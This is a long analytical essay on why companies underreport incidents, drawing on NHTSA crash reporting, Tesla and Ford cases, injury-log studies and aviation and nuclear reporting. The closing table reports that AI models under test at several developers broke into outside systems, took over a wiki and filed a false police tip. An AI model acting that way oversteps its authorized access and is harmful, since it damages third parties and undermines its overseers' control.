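The order runs until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs the White House budget office's approval to collect the reports. It received a three-year approval on 6 March 2023. In a Federal Register (2026) notice on 4 March 2026, two days before that approval ended, NHTSA proposed extending it for three more years. It received 14 comments, most of them supportive. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, backed the extension, while the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, asked for a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA refused and left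 the order unchanged.

By the time NHTSA published its reply in late May, it was asking for a "reinstatement" of the approval, which suggests that the old one had lapsed. Under US law, nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number. A company that skipped a report that spring might therefore have had a defence. But NHTSA's charts include data up to 15 May 2026, so at least some companies kept filing. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

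### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (audit query AQ25002) into whether Tesla was complying with the order. NHTSA had noticed that many of Tesla's reports described crashes that happened several months or more earlier, though most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla had filed many of these late reports in a single batch and the others one at a time. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA attributed the delays to a problem with Tesla's data collection, which Tesla said it had fixed.

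NHTSA sent the company detailed questions in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). The first version, dated 25 September, lists 123 reports. Many of the report numbers are consecutive, which is consistent with filing in batches. A revised version, dated 10 October, moved the deadline for answers from 6 November to 21 November.

NHTSA wanted to know when Tesla first had notice of each crash, because the reporting deadline runs from notice. Whether Tesla broke the rule could therefore depend on where the failure occurred. If a faulty part in the car never sent the crash data, Tesla had no notice from that source. But if the data reached Tesla's servers and a faulty search tool failed to find it, NHTSA could argue that Tesla had received the information, even though nobody had read it. To cover both possibilities, the agency asked for a list of every relevant system outage since August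 2021 and details of any communication parts that had failed.

The letter also shows how Tesla learned of some of these crashes. The sources listed in its reports included "Internal Data Process Review", employees who told the company in person, people who requested their own data, and a federal accident investigator. Tesla's cars send back more data than most, but the company still sometimes relied on people to tell it about a crash.

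NHTSA suspected that Tesla had not reported some other crashes at all. In September it cited allegations of crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla may not have reported to the agency, and it demanded a list of every such crash. In its October letter, NHTSA dropped this demand and asked instead how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data do not support. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. The *Independent* had covered that crash in September under a headline saying that Tesla blamed a drunk driver. If someone alleged that driver assistance was on, Tesla's disagreement would not by itself excuse it from reporting the crash.

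NHTSA does not appear to have published Tesla's answers, a finding or a penalty since then. The public evidence so far shows late reporting and possibly some underreporting, but not concealment. A data fault is a plausible explanation, especially as Tesla did eventually file the reports, and the batch may have been Tesla catching up after finding the fault. But a fault that delays bad news for months does a company little harm unless somebody checks, so the company may give it less attention than a fault that delays sales.

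If all 123 reports broke the rule, and NHTSA treated them as one related series, Tesla would reach the $139 million cap on fines once each report was about 41 days late. After that, the fine would stop growing and give Tesla no further reason to hurry.

### What a manufacturer can't see

A carmaker can go weeks without learning of a fatal crash involving one of its cars. In early 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia and killed people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't regulate carmakers, described both in *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026). According to Consumer Reports (2026), Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB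 contacted it.

Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate how the system performed. The data did not include basic signs of a crash, such as an air bag deployment, and the programme was "never intended to serve L2 SGO requirements", meaning the order's rules for Level 2 systems. The NTSB also found that manufacturers differed in how many crashes they reported and where they got their information. It concluded that NHTSA's data are probably not comprehensive.

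Tesla's system has gaps too. When NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it wrote that Tesla largely received crash data only when an air bag or a similar device had gone off. Only 18% of crashes in police records involve an air bag deployment. Many crashes in police records are too minor for the order's Level 2 rules, so this figure doesn't show what share of reportable crashes Tesla misses. The likely gaps are crashes in which no air bag goes off but the car hits a pedestrian or its occupants go to hospital. A damaged antenna or a poor mobile signal can also keep data on a severe crash from reaching Tesla.

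Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any manufacturer that can monitor its cars to look for reportable crashes. The NTSB would go further and require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturer of such crashes automatically. NHTSA answered in May 2026 that notice of a crash can already come from any source, not only the car's data. That is true, and it means a manufacturer can't ignore a lawsuit because its own data show nothing. But it doesn't help with crashes that nobody tells the manufacturer about, and manufacturers still benefit from not looking for them.

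These differences make it misleading to rank companies by how many crashes they report. Suppose two carmakers each have 1,000 reportable crashes. One detects 90% of them from its cars' data, while the other relies on customers' complaints and hears about 10%. The first will report 900 crashes and the second 100, so the carmaker with better monitoring will look nine times as dangerous. If that carmaker expects newspapers to print such rankings, it has a reason to monitor less.

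NHTSA's workload forecasts illustrate the problem. The agency expects about 2,810 reports of severe crashes a year from automated driving and 3,704 from Level 2 systems, although millions of cars have Level 2 systems and far fewer vehicles are automated. Robotaxis drive all day in busy cities with the automation on, and their companies also have to report tow-aways. Automated vehicles record much more data too, so their companies usually have the details from the start. NHTSA therefore expects companies to update only 4% of these reports, compared with 9% of Level 2 reports.

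Outsiders also can't correct for distance driven, because the order doesn't ask for mileage. In 2026, NHTSA refused to add it, saying the order is an early-warning system and was not designed for comparing companies. This is reasonable for finding defects, since a single strange crash can justify an investigation. But it also means nobody can tell from the reports whether a company reported fewer crashes because its cars improved, because they drove less, or because the company stopped noticing them.

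### What the public can't read

Even a complete file would be hard for outsiders to check. NHTSA removes the day of each crash, leaving the month and year, and withholds the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. This protects privacy but makes it harder to match a report with a police record or news story.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold a crash report's narrative from the public. Through 2025, Tesla did so for nearly all of its reports, while Waymo left most of its narratives readable. NHTSA tells companies to bracket only the words they consider confidential, but it withholds everything they bracket until its chief counsel decides whether the material is confidential. When the *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for more of the crash data, Tesla argued that competitors could use the details to judge how well each version of its software worked.

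That may be a fair objection to releasing software versions. It is less convincing for a description of two cars colliding on a public road, because witnesses can freely share what they saw. Consumer Reports argues that such details should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information and that it would keep reviewing companies' confidentiality claims.

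NHTSA receives the full narrative even when a company withholds it from the public, but withholding it makes outsiders less likely to spot an omission. For example, a witness who read Cruise's narrative could have noticed that it left out the dragging. If Cruise had successfully claimed the narrative as confidential, only people inside the agency could have noticed the omission.

### How to measure what is missing

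One way to measure completeness is to take a list of crashes from another source and count how many the companies reported. NHTSA reviews police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to check that companies are filing, but it doesn't appear to publish the share of crashes it finds missing. No one appears to have published a match rate between all the reports filed under the order and police, insurance and news records. The completeness of the best-known crash reporting scheme for automated vehicles is therefore still largely unmeasured.

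A match rate based on police records could also make a manufacturer's reports look more complete than they are, because the manufacturer is more likely to report crashes that the police record. Suppose there are 1,000 reportable crashes and the police record 400 of them. The manufacturer reports 95% of those 400, because a police inquiry or an insurance claim usually brings the crash to its attention, but only half of the other 600. A researcher working from police records would find a match rate of 95%, although the manufacturer reported only 680 of the 1,000 crashes, or 68%.

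Police records are also incomplete. NHTSA has estimated that about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone are not reported to the police. Police officers often can't tell whether driver assistance was on, so a researcher could find every Tesla crash in a state's files and still not know which ones Tesla had to report.

Insurance claims would catch some crashes the police never hear about, but insurers, like the police, rarely know whether the automation was on. For robotaxis, California's collision reports give the exact date, which would help with matching, but the company writes both reports. A match would show only that it had given the two agencies the same account, and the comparison wouldn't reveal a crash missing from both. San Francisco's emergency call records would be more independent, although they are also incomplete.

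Existing evidence therefore comes mostly from individual failures. Tesla's 123 late reports are the largest known group, but we can't calculate how often it was late without knowing how many of its reports were on time. Ford's two crashes are alarming because both were fatal and neither appeared in the company's own data. But the NTSB chose to investigate them because of their severity and the technology involved, so we can't use them to estimate what share of crashes Ford misses.

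### Disengagements

Companies decide which events count in the DMV's disengagement reports. Test drivers take control for many harmless reasons, such as the end of a shift or a planned detour. The DMV wanted only the cases in which the technology had failed or safe operation required the driver to take over. But a driver who takes over early never finds out whether the car would have crashed, so the company has to judge what would have happened.

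Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, listed 69 cases in which drivers had taken over for safety in its first report, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. It then replayed those cases in a simulator it had built and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. It is debatable which number better reflects the car's safety, and the second depends on Google's own simulator.

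Apple's reports provide the clearest evidence that this discretion distorted the figures. Through June 2018 Apple counted every handover, and recorded more than 76,000 in about 24,600 miles, or roughly three per mile. From July it counted only "important" ones, meaning those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and reported 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. Apple's cars may have improved, but the new definition must account for nearly all of this roughly 6,000-fold drop in a few months. Apple explained the change openly, and its stricter definition was arguably closer to what the DMV wanted. Still, anyone who compared its earlier figures with another company's would have been badly misled.

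A company could also stay out of the figures by classifying its system as driver assistance. Tesla told the DMV that its Full Self-Driving software, which customers were trying out on public roads, was Level 2 driver assistance. California's testing rules therefore didn't apply, and the disengagement reports didn't include the many times those customers took over.

The companies agreed that the figures were poor but blamed the measure, not their own reporting. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's president, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a self-driving car is ready for commercial use. The following month, Waymo said disengagements gave no useful insight into how its system compared with others. Their criticism was fair, because a company testing on empty suburban roads will record fewer disengagements than one testing in central San Francisco, whatever the quality of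 its software. Worse, if managers want a low figure, test drivers may hesitate to take over when they should.

This criticism suited companies that disliked the comparisons, but its validity doesn't depend on their motives. The DMV seems to have reached a similar view, because in drafts of its April 2026 rules it proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports on more specific events, such as system failures and stopped cars.

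### Which features resisted underreporting

Crash reports leave less to the company's judgement. A company can't dispute whether an air bag went off or an ambulance took someone to hospital as easily as it can dispute whether a driver needed to take over. Other people usually know about such events and may keep records of them. That helps explain how Ford learned of the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes even though they were missing from its own data.

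The federal reporting requirement depends only partly on facts outside the manufacturer's control. It also depends on whether the automation was engaged, and for a privately owned car the best evidence of that is usually data the manufacturer controls. The requirement works better for robotaxis, which normally drive with the automation on. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, the company has little room to argue that the crash isn't reportable.

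Counting allegations as notice probably helped too, because a company can't delay reporting until it agrees with the complaint. NHTSA could ask Tesla about a crash reported in the *Independent* without first proving that driver assistance was on. Despite the duty to update reports, Cruise left out a second time that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

The evidence here is modest. We know only about the failures that somebody caught, and undetected failures may be different. The comparison with disengagements is fairly strong evidence that company discretion makes figures unreliable, because Apple's numbers changed so much when its definition changed. It is weaker evidence that crash reports are nearly complete, because showing that would require the missing match rates.

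The June 2025 amendment offers one possible test. It kept the five-day deadline for reporting air bag crashes, but companies no longer had to confirm each month that they had nothing to report. If reports of air bag crashes per mile driven fell after June 2025 and police records showed no similar fall, the monthly confirmation may have been deterring companies from hiding crashes. A researcher would have to get mileage from the companies and sort Tesla's late reports by crash date instead of filing date. The end of duplicate reporting would also lower the count, so the researcher would need to count each crash only once.

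## What other industries show about underreporting

Nobody appears to have published match rates for crashes of automated vehicles, but researchers have matched records of workplace injuries for decades. Their method, capture–recapture, comes partly from wildlife biology. A biologist catches 60 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 50 fish and finds marks on 30 of them, or 60%. The marked fish therefore probably make up about 60% of all the fish in the pond, which puts the total at about 100.

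The same arithmetic works for incidents. Suppose a company's log lists 60 incidents, insurance claims list 50, and 30 appear on both. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. Together the lists name 80 different incidents, so about 20 are on neither.

This only works if the lists are independent, meaning that logged and unlogged incidents are equally likely to lead to claims. Usually logged incidents are more likely to, because a serious accident with witnesses tends to end up on both lists and an accident nobody mentions ends up on neither. Researchers express this dependence as an odds ratio. In the example, 30 logged incidents led to claims and 30 didn't, so the odds of a claim were 1. Of the unlogged incidents, 20 led to claims and an unknown number, x, didn't, so the odds were 20/x. The odds ratio is therefore x/20. If the lists are independent, the ratio is 1 and x is 20. If the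 ratio is 5, x is 100 and the true total is 180, so the log is 33% complete, not 60%.

Missed matches, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If misspelt names hide 3 of the 30 matches, the formula gives 111 incidents instead of 100.

### Injuries missing from employers' logs

American employers have to log injuries at work, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses those logs for an annual survey of about 165,000 workplaces. Workers' compensation, the insurance that replaces part of an injured worker's wages, provides a second list. *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) linked individual records from the two systems in six states for 1998 to 2001. It counted only injuries that kept someone off work for longer than the compensation system's waiting period, seven days in New Mexico and three in the other five states.

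| State | In the employer survey | In compensation records | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 55% | 93% | 96% |
| West Virginia | 76% | 91% | 97% |
| Oregon | 56% | 77% | 88% |
| Wisconsin | 65% | 75% | 92% |
| New Mexico | 51% | 67% | 84% |
| Minnesota | 68% | 65% | 87% |

Across the six states, the survey missed almost 340,000 of roughly 850,000 injuries, the compensation systems missed more than 180,000, and about 69,000 reached neither. These estimates are probably too low because they assume that an injury reported to one system is no more likely to be reported to the other. In some workplaces the same person fills in both forms, and an injury that the worker never mentions to a supervisor rarely reaches either system. If the odds of an injury being reported to one system were five times higher when it was reported to the other, the survey would have missed more than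 610,000 injuries, and in New Mexico the two systems together would have caught 57% of injuries instead of 84%.

The survey caught a smaller share of injuries than workers' compensation did in every state studied except Minnesota. Workers lose money if their compensation claims fail, so they have a reason to pursue them, but they lose nothing if the employer leaves an injury out of the log. The employer may prefer to leave it out for fear that a high injury rate will bring an inspection. Boden and Ozonoff offer both explanations but could not test them, and their method can't distinguish an employer who hid an injury from one who misread the rules. They also could not explain why a survey with the same rules nationwide caught 76% of injuries in West Virginia and 51% in New Mexico, so they declined to extrapolate to the whole country.

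Other estimates are even lower. Boden and Ozonoff cite a Michigan study that put the survey's coverage at 32%, and a Dutch study that found employers had reported about 36% of workplace injuries to the government. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since sponsored a series of studies of the problem, according to its *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*.

Employers left a quarter to a half of these injuries out of the survey, even though most were ordinary and no single one could have threatened a whole industry. If robotaxi companies or AI developers had a similar gap in their reports, that alone would not show that fear of an industry-wide crackdown had caused it.

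### Honda's missing claims

Since 2003, large carmakers have had to send NHTSA quarterly "early warning" reports of claims and notices about deaths and injuries involving their cars. In November 2014 Honda revealed that it had left out 1,729 such cases between July 2003 and June 2014 (Nawaguna, 2015, *Honda will pay 70 million in fines for not reporting car deaths*). It had reported 1,114 over the same period (Americus Times-Recorder, *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*), or about 39% of the cases it should have. Eight of the missing cases involved ruptures of Takata air bags, a defect that led to massive recalls.

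The count did not have to be estimated, because the claims were in Honda's own files. But those files are its only source, so it excludes any death or injury that Honda never heard about. It also covers only one company and doesn't show what other carmakers left out.

Honda told NHTSA that staff had failed to enter the arrival dates of some claims properly, which kept those claims out of its reports, and that coding problems had left out others. It had also interpreted the word "notice" as excluding certain documents from third parties, which reduced the number of deaths it reported. Honda admitted that its systems had failed and that its interpretation was wrong, but did not admit to hiding anything on purpose. This evidence supports calling the case underreporting rather than concealment, though a company that wanted to conceal deaths could have given the same explanations.

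Honda paid $70 million, half for the missing death and injury reports and half for leaving out warranty claims and similar records. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, each half was the most Congress allowed for a related series of violations. By then, the maximum daily fine was $7,000 per violation. If NHTSA had counted each missing case as a separate violation at that rate, Honda would have reached the $35 million cap in about three days, and the remaining eleven years would have added nothing to the fine. The cap matters most for a company with a serious defect to hide, because a large recall can easily cost more than $35 million.

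NHTSA also required two outside audits of Honda's reporting and had Honda agree in advance not to claim any part of the audit reports as confidential. But the order left Honda to arrange the audits itself, and an auditor may be reluctant to embarrass a client.

### Auditors who don't work for the company

The best evidence on this question comes from Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories must submit a pollution audit every year. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Some audits cost less than the measurements they supposedly contained, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements. The regulator could revoke an auditor's licence for false reporting, but this threat did little to prevent it.

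Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy, paying the most accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

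Towards the end, the engineers also took readings at plants in the old system, without warning those auditors. They found that 59% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, while the auditors had reported only 7%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

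Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that weren't paying them, so differences in auditor quality can't explain the drop. The plants also reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

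The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the audits, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if they weren't assigned at random.

The experiment also didn't significantly change the share of plants that submitted no audit, which was roughly three in ten. Pollution is also easier to re-check than an incident, because a factory that was polluting last week is probably still polluting now. Half of the re-checks took place more than ten days after the audit. An auditor checking an incident report after ten days would need logs or video of the incident, which brings back the problem of who controls the records.

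### Leniency for companies that confess

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency began to reduce or waive penalties for companies that found violations through their own monitoring and disclosed them. Under its Audit Policy, a company must report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and usually correct it within 60. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities used it between 1997 and 2003.

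*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) compared 688 facilities that had reported their own violations with facilities that hadn't. It matched them on industry and on two years of inspections, violations and enforcement actions, which produced a sample of 19,986. After reporting, a facility had 20% fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and burst tanks, than expected from its matches. Inspectors also visited it 17% less often.

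Facilities with clean records accounted for most of this. Their releases and inspections both fell by 23%, while facilities with recent violations showed no clear drop in either. Toffel and Short conclude that regulators can learn something useful from a confession if the company has a good record, but little if it has a bad one.

These results are weaker evidence than the Gujarat ones because facilities chose whether to disclose violations. A company that has just hired a competent environmental manager may both disclose old violations and spill less, with or without a leniency policy. The facilities also reported their own releases, so some of the improvement could be underreporting, and inspectors who visited less often would have had fewer chances to notice it. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), nevertheless concludes that companies that disclosed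 had earned their lighter treatment.

Whether leniency encourages reporting also seems to depend on the threat of getting caught. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, an earlier draft by Toffel and Short (2007), cites their own finding that facilities reported their violations more often after an inspection, a prosecution or a warning that the EPA was targeting their industry. The theory of self-reporting predicts this effect, though not every study of the policy finds it. The draft also cites an argument by the economists Pfaff and Sanchirico that companies don't use the policy for significant violations because it is a bad deal for them. Many disclosures concerned paperwork, such as a missing report or a wrong label. A regulator could receive thousands of such disclosures without learning of the violations it most needs to know about.

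### Why pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation gives individuals better protection when they report safety problems. Since 1975, pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report to the space agency NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes what it learns. It also returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter, with a time stamp, and keeps no copy.

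The returned slip is useful if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds out about the mistake some other way. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if they sent NASA a report within ten days. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) counts the ten days from the violation or from when the person became aware of it or should have. Counting from when they should have known reduces the benefit of not looking for mistakes.

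A company that reports an incident is sure to lose something by it, but a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA loses almost nothing, because the FAA can't use the report and NASA won't reveal who sent it. Pilots therefore have enough reason to file even if there is only a small chance that the FAA will hear of the mistake from a controller or a passenger. This is probably why the programme can attract reports of mistakes that nobody else noticed.

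The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or events that reveal a lack of competence, and it isn't available to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA warns people not to send it reports of accidents or crimes, because it forwards them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. A pilot who lands on the wrong runway by mistake can get protection, but not if the landing causes an accident.

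Most of the evidence that protecting people who report incidents increases reporting comes from comparing the number of reports before and after a change. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes how American air traffic controllers filed far more voluntary reports after they got their own protected programme, and officials said the reports had become more candid and detailed. PSQH, a patient safety magazine, reports large increases wherever reporting systems became confidential and sharp drops where courts threatened to expose the people who had reported. FlightGlobal recounted that reporting in the Netherlands suffered after police prosecuted three controllers in 2000 over a runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport.

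Denmark comes closest to a natural experiment, because its rules made incident reports less confidential and then more so. In 1997 its freedom-of-information law forced the aviation authority to disclose the contents of incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007). In 2001 parliament voted unanimously for a new system in which reporting was compulsory but confidential and free of punishment. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains that anyone who breaches the confidentiality commits an offence. According to a Danish paper published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, the new reports revealed many situations in which planes could have ended up on a runway at the wrong time, and the authority and air traffic services acted on them.

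None of this measures underreporting directly. The number of reports can double because people report a larger share of incidents, because more incidents happen, or because people start reporting trivial ones. A sudden improvement in safety is unlikely to explain Denmark's drop, but without an independent count of incidents nobody can say what share went unreported before or after. Almost thirty years after the American programme began, government auditors found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national evaluation of whether it worked (Toffel and Short, 2008).

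Regulators also have to use the reports they get. Many earlier near misses at Washington's National Airport came to light after a plane and a helicopter collided nearby in January 2025, killing 67 people. Senator Tim Kaine said he was troubled by how many there had been and by how little the FAA had done about them, according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025).

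### How often employees bring wrongdoing to light

If a company doesn't report an incident, an employee may. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, industry-specific regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. No single group exposed most of the cases, so a company that deceived its auditor could still be exposed by others.

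Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, but only 14% elsewhere. Health care companies get much of their revenue from the government, and under American law a person who exposes fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers. The comparison suggests that rewards matter, though health care also differs from other industries in many other ways. The risks to employees matter too. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% were fired, quit under pressure or had their jobs changed significantly.

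The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many stayed hidden. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors in 2002, and those auditors had good reason to examine the accounts closely. The economists compared how much fraud was exposed at these companies and at others, and estimated that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times. This assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies.

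If the chance of detecting a hidden incident were also one in three, a company would gain by hiding it unless getting caught added at least twice the cost of the incident itself. Fraud may be a poor guide, though, because it is deliberate from the start and usually leaves a trail in the accounts, whereas an accident can be over in seconds and may leave only a log.

### Reactors and their resident inspectors

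American nuclear power is the closest older parallel to an industry that a single event could threaten as a whole. After Three Mile Island, every reactor owner knew that another company's accident could close its own plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also ran an unusually demanding reporting system. For most of this century, its rules have required operators to report a declared emergency within an hour and less urgent events within four or eight hours. Many events also require a detailed written report within 60 days.

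The NRC also has resident inspectors at the plants, who can enter the control room, read the logs and talk to staff. This should make a hidden event more likely to be detected, although nobody appears to have compared the inspectors' findings with companies' reports to measure how much more likely.

In 1979 the companies also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it worked. Teams that included staff from other companies visited each plant, examined how it was run and graded it. INPO kept the grades from the public but presented them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. A poor grade could also raise a company's insurance costs.

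In March 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but management hadn't changed and INPO hadn't told the public. The NRC's resident inspectors hadn't stopped the sleeping either, much of which happened at night. After the shutdown, INPO put pressure on the company's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees treats this as evidence of how powerful peer pressure can be. But the executives left only after the regulator had closed the plant, so the case is better evidence that peer pressure and regulation work together than that peer pressure can replace regulation.

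American nuclear plants became more reliable during the 1980s and had far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to know how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) contributed, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules over the same years and every plant belonged to INPO, which left no comparison group.

The risk that one accident could threaten the whole nuclear industry did not prevent false reports. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Prosecutors later accused the operator, a FirstEnergy subsidiary, of misleading the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about its inspections of the lid. In 2006 the company accepted that prosecutors could prove employees had done so knowingly, and agreed to pay $28 million under a deferred prosecution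 agreement, the same kind of settlement that Cruise later reached.

### Tokyo Electric's falsified records

Tokyo Electric Power, Japan's largest power company, hid damage to its reactors for years. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric, told the Japanese government about falsified inspection records at the company's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The government did not make the matter public until August 2002, when its nuclear safety agency announced 29 suspected cases of falsification at three plants, including some that concealed cracks in the steel structures around reactor cores. Tokyo Electric's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of the company's reactors were out of service for inspections and repairs.

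Part of the motive came from the rules. Japan had standards for a new reactor but no clear standard for how much wear was acceptable in an old one, so reporting even a harmless crack could mean a long and expensive shutdown. Engineers who were confident that a crack was safe had a reason to leave it out of the records, and doing so may have come to seem normal. In 2003, the government introduced rules for assessing cracks. This reduced B, the cost of reporting, whereas a larger fine for falsification would not have.

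The case is discouraging for any system that relies on employees to report problems. Sugaoka worked for a contractor, not Tokyo Electric, and the authorities gave Tokyo Electric information that identified him. Many people at the company must have known about at least some of the cracks, yet the falsification continued for years.

Other Japanese power companies soon admitted that they too had found cracks and not reported them, much as American banks announced bad loans after Citibank did. But some incidents stayed hidden. Hokuriku Electric had concealed an uncontrolled nuclear reaction during maintenance at its Shika plant in 1999, and it kept quiet in 2002 while other companies were confessing. It admitted the incident only in 2007, after the government had ordered power companies to search their records.

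### Penalties against protection

These cases show fairly consistently that reports are more reliable when someone outside the company has a record or can make one. Compensation claims exposed the gaps in injury logs, and engineers' readings exposed the false audits in Gujarat. Threatening to punish people who file false reports achieved much less where nobody was checking. Gujarat's auditors, for example, could in principle lose their licences for falsifying readings, but they did it anyway.

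Other industries offer conflicting lessons about how to treat people who report incidents. Denmark got more information from aviation workers by promising not to punish them. Honda's case seems to call for larger penalties, because the cap on fines meant that eleven years of missing reports cost no more than a few days of them. Part of the conflict goes away if we separate the penalty for an incident from the penalty for hiding it. Denmark waived the penalty for incidents but kept reporting compulsory, and Honda was fined for failing to report. A regulator can lower the penalty for incidents and raise the one for hiding them, as the theory of self-reporting recommends.

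Even so, too much protection can backfire. Most American states have passed laws that encourage companies to audit their own pollution. Some grant a privilege that keeps the audit from being used as evidence against the company, and some grant immunity from penalties for what it discloses. Guerrero (2011), in *Essays in Regulatory Economics*, compared the effects and found that privilege tended to reduce both toxic pollution and the need for government enforcement, while sweeping immunity increased both. States choose their own laws, so those with immunity may have differed in other ways, but the result is what the theory predicts when companies that confess are penalized too lightly.

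Danish aviation workers reported less once outsiders could read their reports, but publication helped in Mexico. In 2006, the Mexican consumer protection agency began posting online which petrol stations had failed its inspections, often because they sold less petrol than they charged for. Guerrero estimates that this cut the probability of a violation by 20%. Stations that newspapers named lost a little over 2% of their sales that month. The agency published its own inspectors' findings, so stations couldn't keep their names off the list by staying silent, whereas Danish pilots and controllers could avoid publicity by not reporting.

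A regulator could therefore publish its own findings and keep voluntary reports confidential, but this works only if it has findings of its own. When the company holds nearly all the evidence, the regulator must either leave the public knowing little or publish what the company reports and have it report less. Compulsory reporting eases this tradeoff somewhat, if inspectors can detect missing reports.

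The evidence for leniency also comes almost entirely from minor events. The EPA's policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, and the FAA's excludes accidents. A company in a fragile industry is most tempted to hide these incidents, and a waived fine would cover only a small part of what it stands to lose. None of these studies tested whether leniency would persuade a company in Cruise's position to disclose the dragging on the first morning.

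## How AI developers disclosed the incidents of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that AI models under test had entered outside computer systems or used websites in ways their developers had not intended. The table gives the main dates. "Unknown" means that those involved did not give the date. A dash means only that the table has no date and does not imply that a company withheld one.

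| Case | When it happened | When the company detected it | When victims or authorities heard | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents took over a server inside the company | 26 June to 4 July | First alert 27 June; takeover found 5 July | The software's maker heard of the flaw on 6 July | 26 August at the latest, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI: agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert 19 July; link to Hugging Face found 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | The break-in on 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July, from OpenAI |
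| OpenAI: agents took over a German wiki | From May, for about two months | Unknown | European Commission, by 7 September; exact date unknown | 4 September, from outside researchers and Reuters |
| OpenAI: six cases published together | From October 2025 | – | – | 16 September, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI: four cases involving financial, medical and government data | – | Months later for two of them | – | By 16 October, from OpenAI |
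| Anthropic: four break-ins during security tests | – | – | – | 30 July to 9 September, from Anthropic |
| Anthropic: 20 incomplete visa applications sent to the State Department | May and August | – | Anthropic told the government; – | 9 October, from Anthropic |
| Anthropic: false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October, from Anthropic |
| Meta: a model broke into another company | – | – | – | August, from CNN; Meta confirmed it |
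| Google: a model broke into three companies | – | – | – | September, from press reports; Google confirmed it |

### Hugging Face went public first

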